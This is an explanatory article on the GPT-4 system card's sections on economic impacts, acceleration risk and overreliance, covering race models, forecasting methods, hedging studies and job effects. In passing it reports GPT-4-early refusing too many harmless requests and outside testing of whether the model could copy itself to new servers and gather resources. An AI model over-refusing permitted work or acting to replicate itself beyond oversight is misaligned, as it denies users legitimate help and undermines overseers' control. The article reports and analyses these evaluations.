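# The GPT-4 system card on overreliance, economic impacts and acceleration (2023)

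## The GPT-4 system card and the people who worked on it

GPT-4 is a large language model that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released on 14 March 2023. Such a model is first trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. GPT-4 took in text and images and produced text. It scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, the American qualifying test for lawyers, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use the new model, according to Semafor's *OpenAI releases GPT-4, a new version that ‘surpasses ChatGPT’*. Fortune (2023) warned on the day of release that GPT-4 still made things up, and quoted a tweet in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the model "still flawed, still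 limited".

OpenAI released the *GPT-4 System Card* with the model, both as an attachment to the technical report and as a separate document online. It runs to about sixty pages. A system card is a developer's published account of a model's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The technical report itself covers GPT-4's capabilities and leaves out nearly everything about how OpenAI built the model. Three of the card's sections concern effects on society at large: what GPT-4 might do to work and the economy, whether its release might speed up a race between AI developers, and whether people would trust it too much.

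In a footnote, OpenAI names model cards and system cards as the inspiration for the GPT-4 system card and cites three works. The first is *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed that developers had no standard way to document how a trained model performs. They proposed that each released model come with a one- or two-page record that includes measures of bias and fairness, and gave two worked examples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs and one for a model that detects toxic comments. The second is a February 2022 post in which Meta presented "system cards" as a way to explain how AI systems work. The third is OpenAI's own account, from April 2022, of the risks and limitations of its image generator, DALL·E 2.

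In the same footnote, OpenAI explains that it replaced "model" with "system" because it meant to cover the rules for using GPT-4, the controls on access and the monitoring for abuse, as well as the network itself. The three societal sections would not have fit naturally in a document about the model alone, since trust, employment and competition depend heavily on how a company sells a model and what people do with it.

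### How the card is laid out

After an introduction, the GPT-4 system card covers twelve risk areas: hallucinations; harmful content; harms of representation, allocation and quality of service (mostly bias and unequal performance for different groups); disinformation and influence operations; weapons proliferation; privacy; cybersecurity; risky emergent behaviours; interactions with other systems; economic impacts; acceleration; and overreliance. It then describes safeguards and concludes with next steps. OpenAI says the categories overlap and are not meant as an ideal taxonomy, so their order is not a ranking. The card does not cover custom fine-tuning or image inputs.

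The card describes two versions of GPT-4. OpenAI had trained GPT-4-early to follow instructions but had given it few safety measures. GPT-4-launch has the safeguards in place at release, including further training to make it more helpful and less harmful. When OpenAI writes about the risks of GPT-4, it often means GPT-4-early, because the dangers are clearer with fewer safeguards. Readers can easily miss this and mistake some of the worst examples in the card for the behaviour of the public product. OpenAI also states that it cherry-picked the examples to illustrate kinds of harm, so they don't show how often each kind occurs. The comparison leaves out the base model, which had none of this extra training, because OpenAI's outside testers found it hard to use.

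Hallucination comes first among the twelve areas, and several later ones depend on it. OpenAI defines it as the tendency to "produce content that is nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources". A closed-domain hallucination contradicts or adds to a source the model was given, as when a summary of an article includes facts that are not in the article. An open-domain hallucination is a confident false statement about the world, with no source text involved. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4-launch scored 29 percentage points better than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points better at avoiding open-domain ones. OpenAI also saw a risk in this improvement, because people come to trust a model that is usually right, and its remaining errors may then do more damage.

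Much of the evidence in the card comes from outsiders. OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts for what it calls red teaming, a structured search for flaws in which testers think like attackers. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education, healthcare, economics and human-computer interaction. OpenAI concedes that the group leaned towards people with higher degrees or industry experience and with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its selection process probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms. The acknowledgements list 41 of the experts, with a note that taking part did not mean endorsing OpenAI's deployment plans.

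The testers' work varied considerably by area. According to OpenAI, those testing weapons risks put a set of questions to both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and finished their research sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours. Cybersecurity testers found that the model could explain a vulnerability if the source code was short enough for it to read, but was poor at building an attack to exploit it. The Alignment Research Center, an outside research group, tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers and gather resources on its own. It could not, though the group was unable to fine-tune the model and never had the final version. In chemistry, a tester connected GPT-4 to a literature search, a molecule database and a tool for checking whether chemicals could be bought, and used them together to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug.

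Economic Impacts (section 2.11), Acceleration (2.12) and Overreliance (2.13) come at the end of this series. Unlike earlier sections, they contain no sample prompts or side-by-side answers from GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch, because no single output can show that an employer will need fewer staff or that a rival company has brought its own launch forward. OpenAI's numerical tests did not cover these subjects either, since it had built them around its content policy, for things like hate speech and advice on self-harm. The three sections therefore draw on other material, such as published research on productivity, early studies of users and, for acceleration, forecasters' predictions about different ways of launching GPT-4.

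To make GPT-4 safer, OpenAI first filtered some erotic material out of the text from which the model learned. It then relied mainly on reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and those predictions serve as the reward for training GPT-4. OpenAI also used what it calls rule-based reward models. In this method, a copy of GPT-4 reads an answer along with a rubric written by people and sorts the answer into a category, such as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal, or an answer with forbidden content. Training then rewards GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests. It also rewards GPT-4 for answering harmless ones, because GPT-4-early tended to refuse too much.

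OpenAI also used GPT-4 to help reduce closed-domain hallucination. The model answered a prompt, listed the hallucinations in its answer, rewrote the answer without them and checked the new version, repeating the process up to five times. OpenAI added pairs of original and corrected answers to the training data. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, and that the share of toxic text on a standard set of prompts fell from 6.48% to 0.73%. The company also had usage policies, automated classifiers and human reviewers, and it warned, suspended or banned users who kept breaking the rules.

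Most of these measures control what the model writes and who may use it. They have little effect on wages or on a competing developer's plans. For overreliance, OpenAI points to product warnings and user education documents. In the system card's conclusion, OpenAI asks other developers to adopt several layers of defence, test models with real-world use in mind, look for risks that emerge only in more capable systems, and expect sudden jumps in ability when people fine-tune or prompt a model in new ways. Its list of topics for further research begins with the economic effects of AI and automation and the structures that would ease the transition.

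### From August 2022 to March 2023

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts that month. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, on a model from the GPT-3.5 family, it was already testing the stronger GPT-4.

OpenAI kept changing the model after it "finished training" in August, so the phrase evidently refers to the long first stage, in which the network learns to predict text. For the later changes, OpenAI used answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false as one source of data for reducing hallucination. OpenAI's staff ran adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch on 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

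In the copy of the card attached to the technical report, OpenAI says it spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration. In the separate copy it says six months, and notes in a footnote that some of the work, such as safety tests on earlier versions, began before that. Neither figure matches the time between the end of training in early August and the launch on 14 March, which is a little over seven months. In both copies OpenAI gives the worry about racing as one reason for the wait.

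### Who did what

The technical report has several pages of credits, grouped by task and listed alphabetically within each task. OpenAI lists Sandhini Agarwal and Gretchen Krueger as co-leads of the system card and Lama Ahmad as lead of the expert red teaming. Pamela Mishkin led the economic impact and overreliance evaluations, which were behind two of the three societal sections.

The credits list Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Aalok Mehta and Mishkin for economic impact, and Miles Brundage, Michael Lampe and Mishkin for overreliance. Eloundou also co-led the safety evaluations, and Lampe led the privacy evaluations. Manning also appears among the outside testers and among the people OpenAI thanks for comments on drafts of the card, which suggests that the line between staff and outside experts was not very sharp in the economic impact work.

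The credits list Alan Hickey, Daniel Kokotajlo, Cullen O'Keefe and Sarah Shoker under a separate heading, "Acceleration forecasting". Shoker is also the only person credited for red teaming on non-proliferation, humanitarian law and national security. All four also appear in a list of about forty people who worked on the card and the analysis of broader impacts.

These credits list people's contributions but don't show who wrote which sentence. Someone listed under "acceleration forecasting" might have framed the questions, recruited the forecasters, worked through their answers or drafted the text, and because the names are in alphabetical order, readers can't tell who did the most. Some of the wording also came from GPT-4, which OpenAI says it used to summarise and copyedit text while preparing the card.

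Several of these people had been studying the effects of OpenAI's models for years, as works cited in the card show. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an ancestor of GPT-4, in February 2019 and released it in stages, starting with smaller versions and ending in November with the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Brundage and Krueger co-wrote a report published that November, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. How to release a model had by then become a research subject, and it came up again in the 2023 forecasting exercise, this time in relation to rival developers. Brundage was first author of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* in April 2020, with Krueger and O'Keefe among many co-authors, and the GPT-4 card takes its definition of red teaming from that paper. Brundage, Krueger and Mishkin all co-wrote OpenAI's 2021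 paper on a model that writes computer code.

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, a post, followed in March 2022. Five of its eight authors also had roles in the GPT-4 work described here. Agarwal and Krueger led the card, Eloundou and Mishkin worked on economic impact, and Brundage and Mishkin worked on overreliance. In the card, OpenAI cites the post for its deployment strategy of applying what it learns from one release to the next.

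## How OpenAI studied whether releasing GPT-4 would speed up an AI race

Most of the GPT-4 system card covers the effects the model might have when people use it, but the three-paragraph section 2.12, "Acceleration", considers how its release might affect other AI developers. OpenAI worries about racing dynamics, in which developers take less care or time because they fear a rival will get there first. It expects such racing to lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring powerful AI sooner, and it calls the danger of these harms "acceleration risk".

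The three harms can occur separately. A rival might launch two months early and still run every test it had planned, or it might keep to its schedule but copy a bad practice. Anyone measuring acceleration risk therefore has to decide which harms to count.

In a footnote, OpenAI quotes its Charter, the company's statement of principles. There OpenAI warns that the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do most human work, could become a race that leaves no time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to stop competing with it and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI would settle the details case by case.

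This promise hardly applied to GPT-4. It covers the end of a race that another project is winning, and it leaves OpenAI to judge whether that project deserves help. In March 2023 the concern was an earlier kind of race, in which companies were competing to sell products and OpenAI was ahead.

### The race model that OpenAI cites

For background on acceleration risk, OpenAI refers readers to *Racing to the Precipice*, a short mathematical paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). They imagine several teams competing to build the first true AI, which they assume will be very powerful. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise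 causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. With *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and with *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When the maximum capability μ is large, skill mostly decides the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, since its own victory brings *s* on average and a rival's brings *s*(1 − *e*). But the team also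 adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*), up to a limit of 1. The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(*en*).

With *e* = 1 and μ = 1, that formula gives a 50% chance of disaster for two teams and 80% for five. If the two teams halve their enmity, the risk falls to zero.

What the teams know about each other also matters, and here the result surprised even Armstrong and colleagues. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with *e* = 1:

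| What each team knows | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability only | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks with safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader drops precautions if a rival is close behind. Neither incentive exists when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and in this model that is always the safest condition. The other patterns have exceptions. For example, if enmity is low and skill matters little, making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

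The model is partly useful for thinking about GPT-4. A successful launch can attract new companies, which raises *n*. OpenAI also published GPT-4's scores on a long list of exams and benchmarks, so rivals had a fair idea of how far behind they were. In the model, both changes would usually make things worse. But the model doesn't include time, so it can't show whether a launch brings powerful AI forward, which is one of the three parts of what OpenAI means by acceleration risk. It also leaves out the spread of norms from one lab to another.

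It also treats safety only as a disadvantage. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that teams may need at least some safety for their systems to work in the real world. That seems right for a commercial chatbot, since customers will soon stop paying for a product that often embarrasses them. The objection is less convincing for dangers that customers never see.

In the paper, "information" means knowledge of who is ahead, not technical know-how, which makes rivals more capable. OpenAI left nearly all such know-how out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. In the LessWrong thread *GPT-4*, one commenter argued that exact formulas and negative results might have been enough of a roadmap for another competitor to start months or years earlier. On that view, OpenAI's secrecy did more to limit acceleration than anything in section 2.12.

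### What the forecasters predicted

OpenAI recruited what it calls expert forecasters and asked them how changes to the GPT-4 launch, such as its timing, communications strategy and method of commercialization, would affect "concrete indicators" of acceleration risk. According to a footnote, OpenAI judged expertise by people's measured record in forecasting competitions, so forecasters did not need a background in AI or in selling it.

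The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including delaying the release by a further six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3, its 2020 predecessor. OpenAI doesn't name the other changes, and it reports nothing about commercialization, although that had been one of its three examples.

OpenAI then questions how well a quiet launch would work. It had learned from "recent deployments", probably a reference to ChatGPT, that low publicity can do only so much, particularly when a product gives people new abilities that are easy to use. A company can't keep a launch quiet by limiting its own publicity if users spread the news themselves.

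These results are hard to check because OpenAI doesn't report how many forecasters took part, exactly what it asked them, which indicators it used, what probabilities the forecasters gave or how far they disagreed. It also doesn't give the size of either effect. A delay would "reduce acceleration" whether it lowered the chance of some bad outcome from 60% to 58% or from 60% to 20%. The smaller drop would hardly justify holding back a product for half a year, but the larger one might.

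An invented example shows what such a forecast involves, and why a full set of numbers would still leave a problem. None of these figures come from OpenAI. Suppose it asks, "Will another company release a model that matches GPT-4's exam scores by the end of March 2024?" A forecaster called Ana gives two answers:

- If OpenAI launches GPT-4 in March 2023, 60%.
- If OpenAI launches GPT-4 in September 2023, 45%.

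Each answer is a conditional forecast, the probability of an event given a particular decision. The gap of 15 percentage points between Ana's answers is her estimate of how much the delay would change the probability. A second forecaster, Ben, thinks the launch date makes no difference, so he answers 60% both times.

OpenAI launches in March, and a rival matches GPT-4 in February 2024. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened. Both forecasters score (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, where 0 is perfect, even though they disagreed completely about the effect of a delay. Only their forecasts for a September launch could have separated them, and that launch never took place. More forecasters or more questions about GPT-4 would not help, because no forecast about a September launch could be scored.

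The choice of question also matters a great deal. With a fixed deadline of March 2024, a September launch gives rivals six months to respond to GPT-4 instead of twelve, so Ana's lower number might mean only that the same race would start later. Asking about the first year after each launch would avoid this problem, but it wouldn't measure any change in when powerful AI arrives.

Asking forecasters what would happen if OpenAI delayed the release can also produce misleading answers. A forecaster might think that OpenAI would wait until September only if its rivals looked weak or testers had found something alarming. Either would change the odds of a rival catching up, regardless of the effect of the delay itself. To get a useful answer, OpenAI would have had to tell the forecasters to imagine the same world with only the release date changed. It may well have done so, but the system card omits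 the wording of the questions.

Ordinary forecasts about AI are much easier to check. The 2023 post *AI forecasting two years in* covers predictions of how well AI systems would score on two standard tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, by 30 June 2023. After that date, the author could compare the predictions with the actual scores. In an earlier round, the forecasters underestimated progress so much that the actual results were at the far end of the range they had thought possible. A good record in forecasting competitions is some reason to trust someone's forecasts, but AI progress has surprised professional forecasters.

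OpenAI could have let outsiders check half of its exercise by publishing the forecasts for the launch it chose. If those forecasts had proved accurate, outsiders would have had more reason to trust the same forecasters' predictions about a delay. OpenAI calls its approach "still experimental" and says it is working on more reliable estimates.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the four researchers credited with the forecasting, described his time at OpenAI in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, a 2024 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He says he spent about two years on the policy research team, working mostly on forecasting and on strategy for handling AGI. He left in April 2024 because he had lost hope that the company would handle AGI responsibly. He describes the job in general and does not provide the missing numbers.

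Kokotajlo says his biggest mistake in a 2021 scenario of the coming years was to assume that once AI made mass propaganda and censorship technically possible, somebody would soon be doing it. Forecasters who predict how rivals will react to a launch could easily make the same mistake, because a company may be able to copy a product long before it decides to. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project and, according to Lawfare, has co-written a policy roadmap on how to delay superintelligence.

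### Whether OpenAI had already delayed the release

OpenAI said that concern about an AI race was one reason it spent months on safety work before launching GPT-4. It gave the length of this work as eight months in the first version of the technical report and six months in later versions, but did not change the forecasters' predictions.

The change affects how long the delay in the forecast looks. A further six months would have doubled the period of safety work under the later figure of six months, but lengthened it by three quarters under the earlier figure of eight. Neither figure shows how much of that time OpenAI spent waiting to avoid speeding up a race, because it was also testing and retraining the model during those months.

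Readers on LessWrong, a forum with many members who worry about advanced AI, noticed the problem within days. One of them quoted the section in the *GPT-4* thread and pointed out that OpenAI had explained why it didn't rely on a quiet launch, but not why it didn't wait another six months. The reader guessed that OpenAI saw little benefit in delaying beyond eight months, but still saw an obvious gap between the company's stated concern and its actions.

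Another reader replied that the text didn't show whether OpenAI had already delayed the release because of the forecasters, or for how long. The first reader then pointed out that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. The other answered that this didn't settle the question, because OpenAI might not have needed eight months for safety research. This reader added that if OpenAI had launched after twelve months, it could have described all twelve as testing and improvement.

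The reply is fair, and the card doesn't answer it, because OpenAI doesn't say when it consulted the forecasters or which launch date they took as their starting point. If it asked them in the autumn of 2022 about a launch planned for that winter, part of the "further six months" of delay may have already happened. If it asked them in February 2023, it heard that a delay would help and launched a few weeks later anyway. Either way, the complaint about the missing reason stands. OpenAI may have had a good reason, such as the value of learning from real users, which it mentions elsewhere in the card, but it never weighs that against the forecast.

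### The study of international stability

OpenAI also separately evaluated GPT-4's effect on international stability. It concluded that the most likely international effect was greater demand for competitors' products in other countries. People who see or read about what GPT-4 can do will want something like it, and some will turn to a local supplier. China is the obvious example, since OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there.

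OpenAI says it also found "a lengthy list" of structural factors that can speed up AI development, and gives four examples: government innovation policies, informal alliances between states, the passing of unwritten know-how between scientists, and existing export control agreements. It doesn't explain how each one works. Governments use export controls to slow other countries down, but the controls can also persuade a country that has lost its foreign suppliers to build its own industry, which may be what OpenAI meant. No single company controls any of these four factors, which limits what it could achieve by changing a launch date.

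OpenAI does not describe the method of this study or name its authors. Sarah Shoker, another of the four people credited with the acceleration forecasting, worked on closely related questions. Lawfare's short biography of her describes her as the leader of OpenAI's Geopolitics Team, which studied how AGI might affect international security. She also co-wrote research on confidence-building measures for AI. In diplomacy, confidence-building measures are steps that make rival states less likely to misunderstand each other.

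Some outsiders doubted that any company could do much about the race. Welch and Schneider (2023), in *GPT-4*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast released three days after the launch, highlight a remark that racing could hardly be removed from the system while the United States has a peer competitor that treats AI as a critical strategic technology. If that is right, a delay by OpenAI would have changed the order of events more than their pace. The forecasters apparently expected a delay to do more, but without their numbers nobody can tell how much more.

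### What happened after the launch

On 22 March 2023, eight days after the release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to simultaneously stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI's forecasters had also considered a six-month delay, but one in which a single company held back a finished model while everyone else carried on.

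In the race model, a team that raises its safety level alone mainly improves its rivals' chances. An agreement can do better, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest using one to help all the teams leave a dangerous equilibrium together. The leading labs did not adopt the pause, so there is no outcome to compare with either proposal. The letter shows that many people outside the company shared OpenAI's fear of a race, but it did not measure whether there was one.

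Rival models arrived quickly, but their timing suggests that GPT-4's release didn't prompt them. Anthropic released its model Claude on the same day as GPT-4, and the Chinese company Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie two days later. Both companies had clearly been working on their models for some time. ChatGPT may have hurried them, but they had little chance to react to GPT-4.

The change in behaviour is clearer over a longer period. Commenting on *GPT-4* (2023), Robert_AIZI's summary of the launch, the writer gwern recalled that OpenAI had "no genuine competition" from 2020 to mid-2021 because everyone with a comparable model was keeping it unreleased. By February 2024, according to Fortune's *What AI has in common with the great tea race* (2024), OpenAI and Google were releasing models and features "at a furious pace". Within two weeks, Google widely released its most powerful model, Gemini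 1.0 Ultra, and then began a limited launch of a smaller model that was just as capable.

One would expect this if OpenAI's launches had started a race, if ChatGPT alone had started one, or if computing power and investment had reached the point where several companies could build such models at about the same time. Fortune also noticed a seasonal pattern, with a similar glut of releases in the first quarter of 2023. It is impossible to isolate the effect of GPT-4 or score the forecast without knowing what Google and the others would have done if OpenAI had waited until September.

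OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework is more directly relevant to the fear that safety standards would fall. The framework sets out which safeguards OpenAI's most capable models need, and the new version allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

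A reasonable argument for the provision is that strict limits on one company's model protect the public less once a dangerous capability is freely available elsewhere. But the provision also makes OpenAI's safeguards depend partly on what its least careful competitor does, which is very close to what OpenAI warned about in 2023. The provision is not evidence about the effect of GPT-4, which was released two years earlier. If OpenAI ever uses it and announces this as promised, that would be a public case of one developer's release changing another's safeguards, and better evidence of a race than a list of launch dates.

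## What the card said about overreliance and about jobs, and how the claims have held up

In section 2.13 of the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI says overreliance occurs when users "excessively trust and depend on the model", so that mistakes may go unnoticed. This can happen in three ways. Users may trust the model so much that they stop looking for errors. They may check its work less carefully than the task requires; a contract, for example, needs a closer read than a party invitation. Or they may use it in a field they don't know, where they would struggle to recognise a mistake.

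OpenAI cites *Overreliance on AI* (Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2022), a Microsoft review of about 60 papers. Under the review's simpler test, overreliance occurs when users start accepting incorrect outputs. This is easier to measure but can give odd results. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a follow-up review, borrows an example in which a person who is right 60% of the time takes advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Taking the advice is sensible, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. OpenAI's word "excessively" allows for such cases, but then someone has to decide how much trust the model deserves.

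### Why a more truthful model could do more harm

OpenAI expects overreliance to grow as models improve, making the remaining hallucinations more dangerous. People who find a model reliable on subjects they know may also trust it on unfamiliar ones.

A more accurate model can do more harm, as the card claims, but only if people cut back enough on checking its answers. Suppose a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, and its users check 80% of the answers and catch every error in those. They miss errors in 4% of all answers. If a better model gets only 10% wrong but its users check only half of the answers, they miss errors in 5%, even though the error rate has halved. Had they kept checking 80%, they would have missed errors in only 2%. OpenAI doesn't report how GPT-4 changed people's checking, so the card's warning is reasonable but not backed by a measurement.

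The remaining errors may also be harder to spot. OpenAI says GPT-4's mistakes are often more convincing than those of earlier models, because it sounds authoritative or surrounds them with accurate detail. One test question asked for the surname of an American guitarist and rock singer called Elvis who was the son of an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins, a mistake many readers would miss.

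### The remedies and what OpenAI measured

OpenAI lists documentation and hedging, the model's cautious wording about its own answers, as its existing protections. It leaves much of the remaining work to developers who build products on GPT-4. It says they should explain the system's abilities and limits, tell users to evaluate its answers critically, avoid suggesting that it is human, and consider how changes to its tone or apparent personality might affect people. OpenAI reports no test of whether these measures work. It also sold ChatGPT directly to the public, so the same advice applied to its own product.

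*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists among its references a randomised controlled trial titled *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*.

OpenAI also presents its training on refusals as a remedy for overreliance. One aim was to discourage users from ignoring refusals, since people soon learn to work around a model that refuses too much. Besides the drop in answers to forbidden requests, OpenAI reports that GPT-4 followed its policies on sensitive requests, such as medical advice, 29% more often than GPT-3.5. But a model that refuses every dangerous request can still make factual errors that users copy, such as a wrong date in a history essay.

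The figures for hallucination are more relevant to overreliance. In addition to the gains of 19 and 29 percentage points over GPT-3.5, OpenAI says its work on hallucinations raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test that presents the model with tempting falsehoods, from 30% for an earlier version to around 60%. These results show that users have fewer errors to miss, but not whether users got better or worse at noticing the errors that remain. The concern about a more truthful model was that users would get worse at this.

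GPT-4's confidence also became a less reliable guide to its accuracy during training. OpenAI tested this on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by grouping the answers according to the probability the model gave them and checking how many in each group were right. In a well-calibrated model, about 80% of the answers given an 80% probability are correct. GPT-4 came close to this after its first stage of training, but the card says that the later training, which made the model more helpful and safer, "hurts calibration significantly". The later training therefore damaged a signal that could have helped users judge when to be careful. The test measured internal probabilities, though, and a model's wording can be more or less cautious than its probabilities warrant.

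### Whether hedging makes people more careful

The section's most surprising claim is that hedging may backfire. OpenAI says some of its early studies suggest that users come to trust the model because it seems cautious, and that they may pay less attention to its warnings over time. It does not describe the studies' design or results. GPT-4's hedging also did not always reflect doubt about facts, since some versions hedged when asked whether women should be allowed to vote.

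A hedge could make people doubt the answer it is attached to, and it could also make them trust the model's other answers more. The evidence for the first effect is strong. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". Passi and colleagues also describe a study in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but…" reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

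So hedges would be useful if models put them in the right places, but recent evidence suggests they usually don't. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of the models' wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40% of the time, so a hedge was only a weak sign of error. The models' wording scored 0.56 at separating wrong answers from right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models did especially badly on questions that left out what they referred to. Only 27 of their 471 attempted answers to such questions stated an assumption or noted the missing context.

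*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) comes closest to testing OpenAI's claim. When the experimenters placed hedges exactly on the AI's errors, people's acceptance of those errors fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct answers did not change significantly. When the system chose where to hedge, 69% of its hedges fell on real errors. Acceptance of those errors fell from 57% to 41%, while acceptance of correct answers that it wrongly hedged fell from 87% to 49%. Acceptance of the errors it failed to hedge rose from 56% to 62%. This rise fits OpenAI's theory, since people who expect a warning may relax when none appears. But none of the differences with self-chosen hedges were statistically significant, so the theory is plausible but not established.

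Visual cues also have a mixed record. Passi and colleagues describe one study in which highlighting the most uncertain words in a model's output more than doubled people's accuracy when they researched cars, and another in which similar highlights did not significantly help programmers. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often overall. A coarser format, which marked relations within the answer, led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches, and they reported relying on the AI more. The display seems to have replaced some of the checking it should have encouraged. This is the best support so far for OpenAI's broader suspicion, although it concerns visual marks rather than cautious wording.

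### Lost skills and emotional reliance

OpenAI also warns that people who depend on the model may fail to develop new skills or lose important ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, a 2025 position paper, lists such deskilling among the risks and argues that researchers need better ways to measure overreliance.

Undark's *Are We Offloading Critical Thinking to Chatbots?* (2025) discusses a Microsoft study that linked the use of generative AI to less effortful thinking. Lev Tankelevitch, who co-wrote the study, told Undark that people may review AI output less critically when they see a task as low-stakes, which is often a sensible way to save time. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises a study of 77 people in which researchers planted plausible misinformation in a model's answers. The people who relied on the model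 most tended to copy whole paragraphs, skip the step of understanding the task, and accept false information even after hesitating.

Someone who works like this every day may well learn less, but neither study shows that people lost a skill. To show that, researchers would need to take the AI away after some months and compare its users with similar people who had worked without it.

By 2024 OpenAI was also worried about emotional dependence. Its *GPT-4o System Card*, for a later model that could hold spoken conversations, reports that some testers used language suggesting a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." These cases seemed harmless to OpenAI, but it wanted to study longer use. It thought such relationships might help lonely people while reducing their need for human company, and that letting users interrupt the model at any time might affect how they talk to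 other people. It also noted that remembering details about a user makes a product more compelling and more likely to create dependence.

In 2023, OpenAI briefly advised developers to think about their models' tone and personality, and it later built a related test. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduces a set of conversations for checking whether ChatGPT produces content that breaks the company's rules on unhealthy emotional dependence. It compares the default model of 15 August 2025 with an update launched on 3 October, using other language models to grade the answers. Measuring a model's behaviour is progress from describing a worry, but the test doesn't measure dependence itself, since a person could become very attached to a chatbot that never breaks a rule.

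### What OpenAI expected for jobs

In section 2.11, on economic impacts, OpenAI says that GPT-4 or its successors may automate some jobs and displace workers, and that wages could fall because the model is cheaper than human labor. It expects effects even on work that requires years of education, such as legal services. It also expects unequal access to the new tools, and notes that earlier waves of automation increased inequality. Nearly all of these claims are about what may happen and give no amounts or dates, so they would be hard to prove wrong.

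The studies that OpenAI cites on call centres, writing and coding are mostly about AI helping people do their jobs, and they involve earlier systems, including GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. OpenAI acknowledges this emphasis. In 2023, the studies were reasonable grounds for expecting higher productivity, but they provide much less evidence about displacement.

The GPT-4 system card makes a more unusual prediction that the model could entrench established companies. Its example is the question "What is the best bagel place in New York?" ChatGPT gives one response instead of a search engine's list of shops. If the model's temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, everyone who asks the question in those words gets the same shop. GPT-4 had also learned very little about events after September 2021, so it was very unlikely to recommend a shop that opened in 2022. The mechanism is convincing,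 but the size of the effect depends on how many customers ask a chatbot and whether it can look up newer information. Launch partners also told OpenAI that GPT-4 made new applications easier to build, which could help newcomers compete.

OpenAI promised to monitor these effects through experiments on workers doing more complex tasks, surveys of users and firms, and a programme giving researchers access to its models. In the technical report, it said it would soon publish "initial ideas for projecting AI's possible economic impacts".

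### Counting the tasks a model could speed up

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) made such a projection in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI and had contributed to the card's economic section, and the fourth, Daniel Rock, was at the University of Pennsylvania. The second "GPTs" in the title stands for general-purpose technologies, such as printing and the steam engine.

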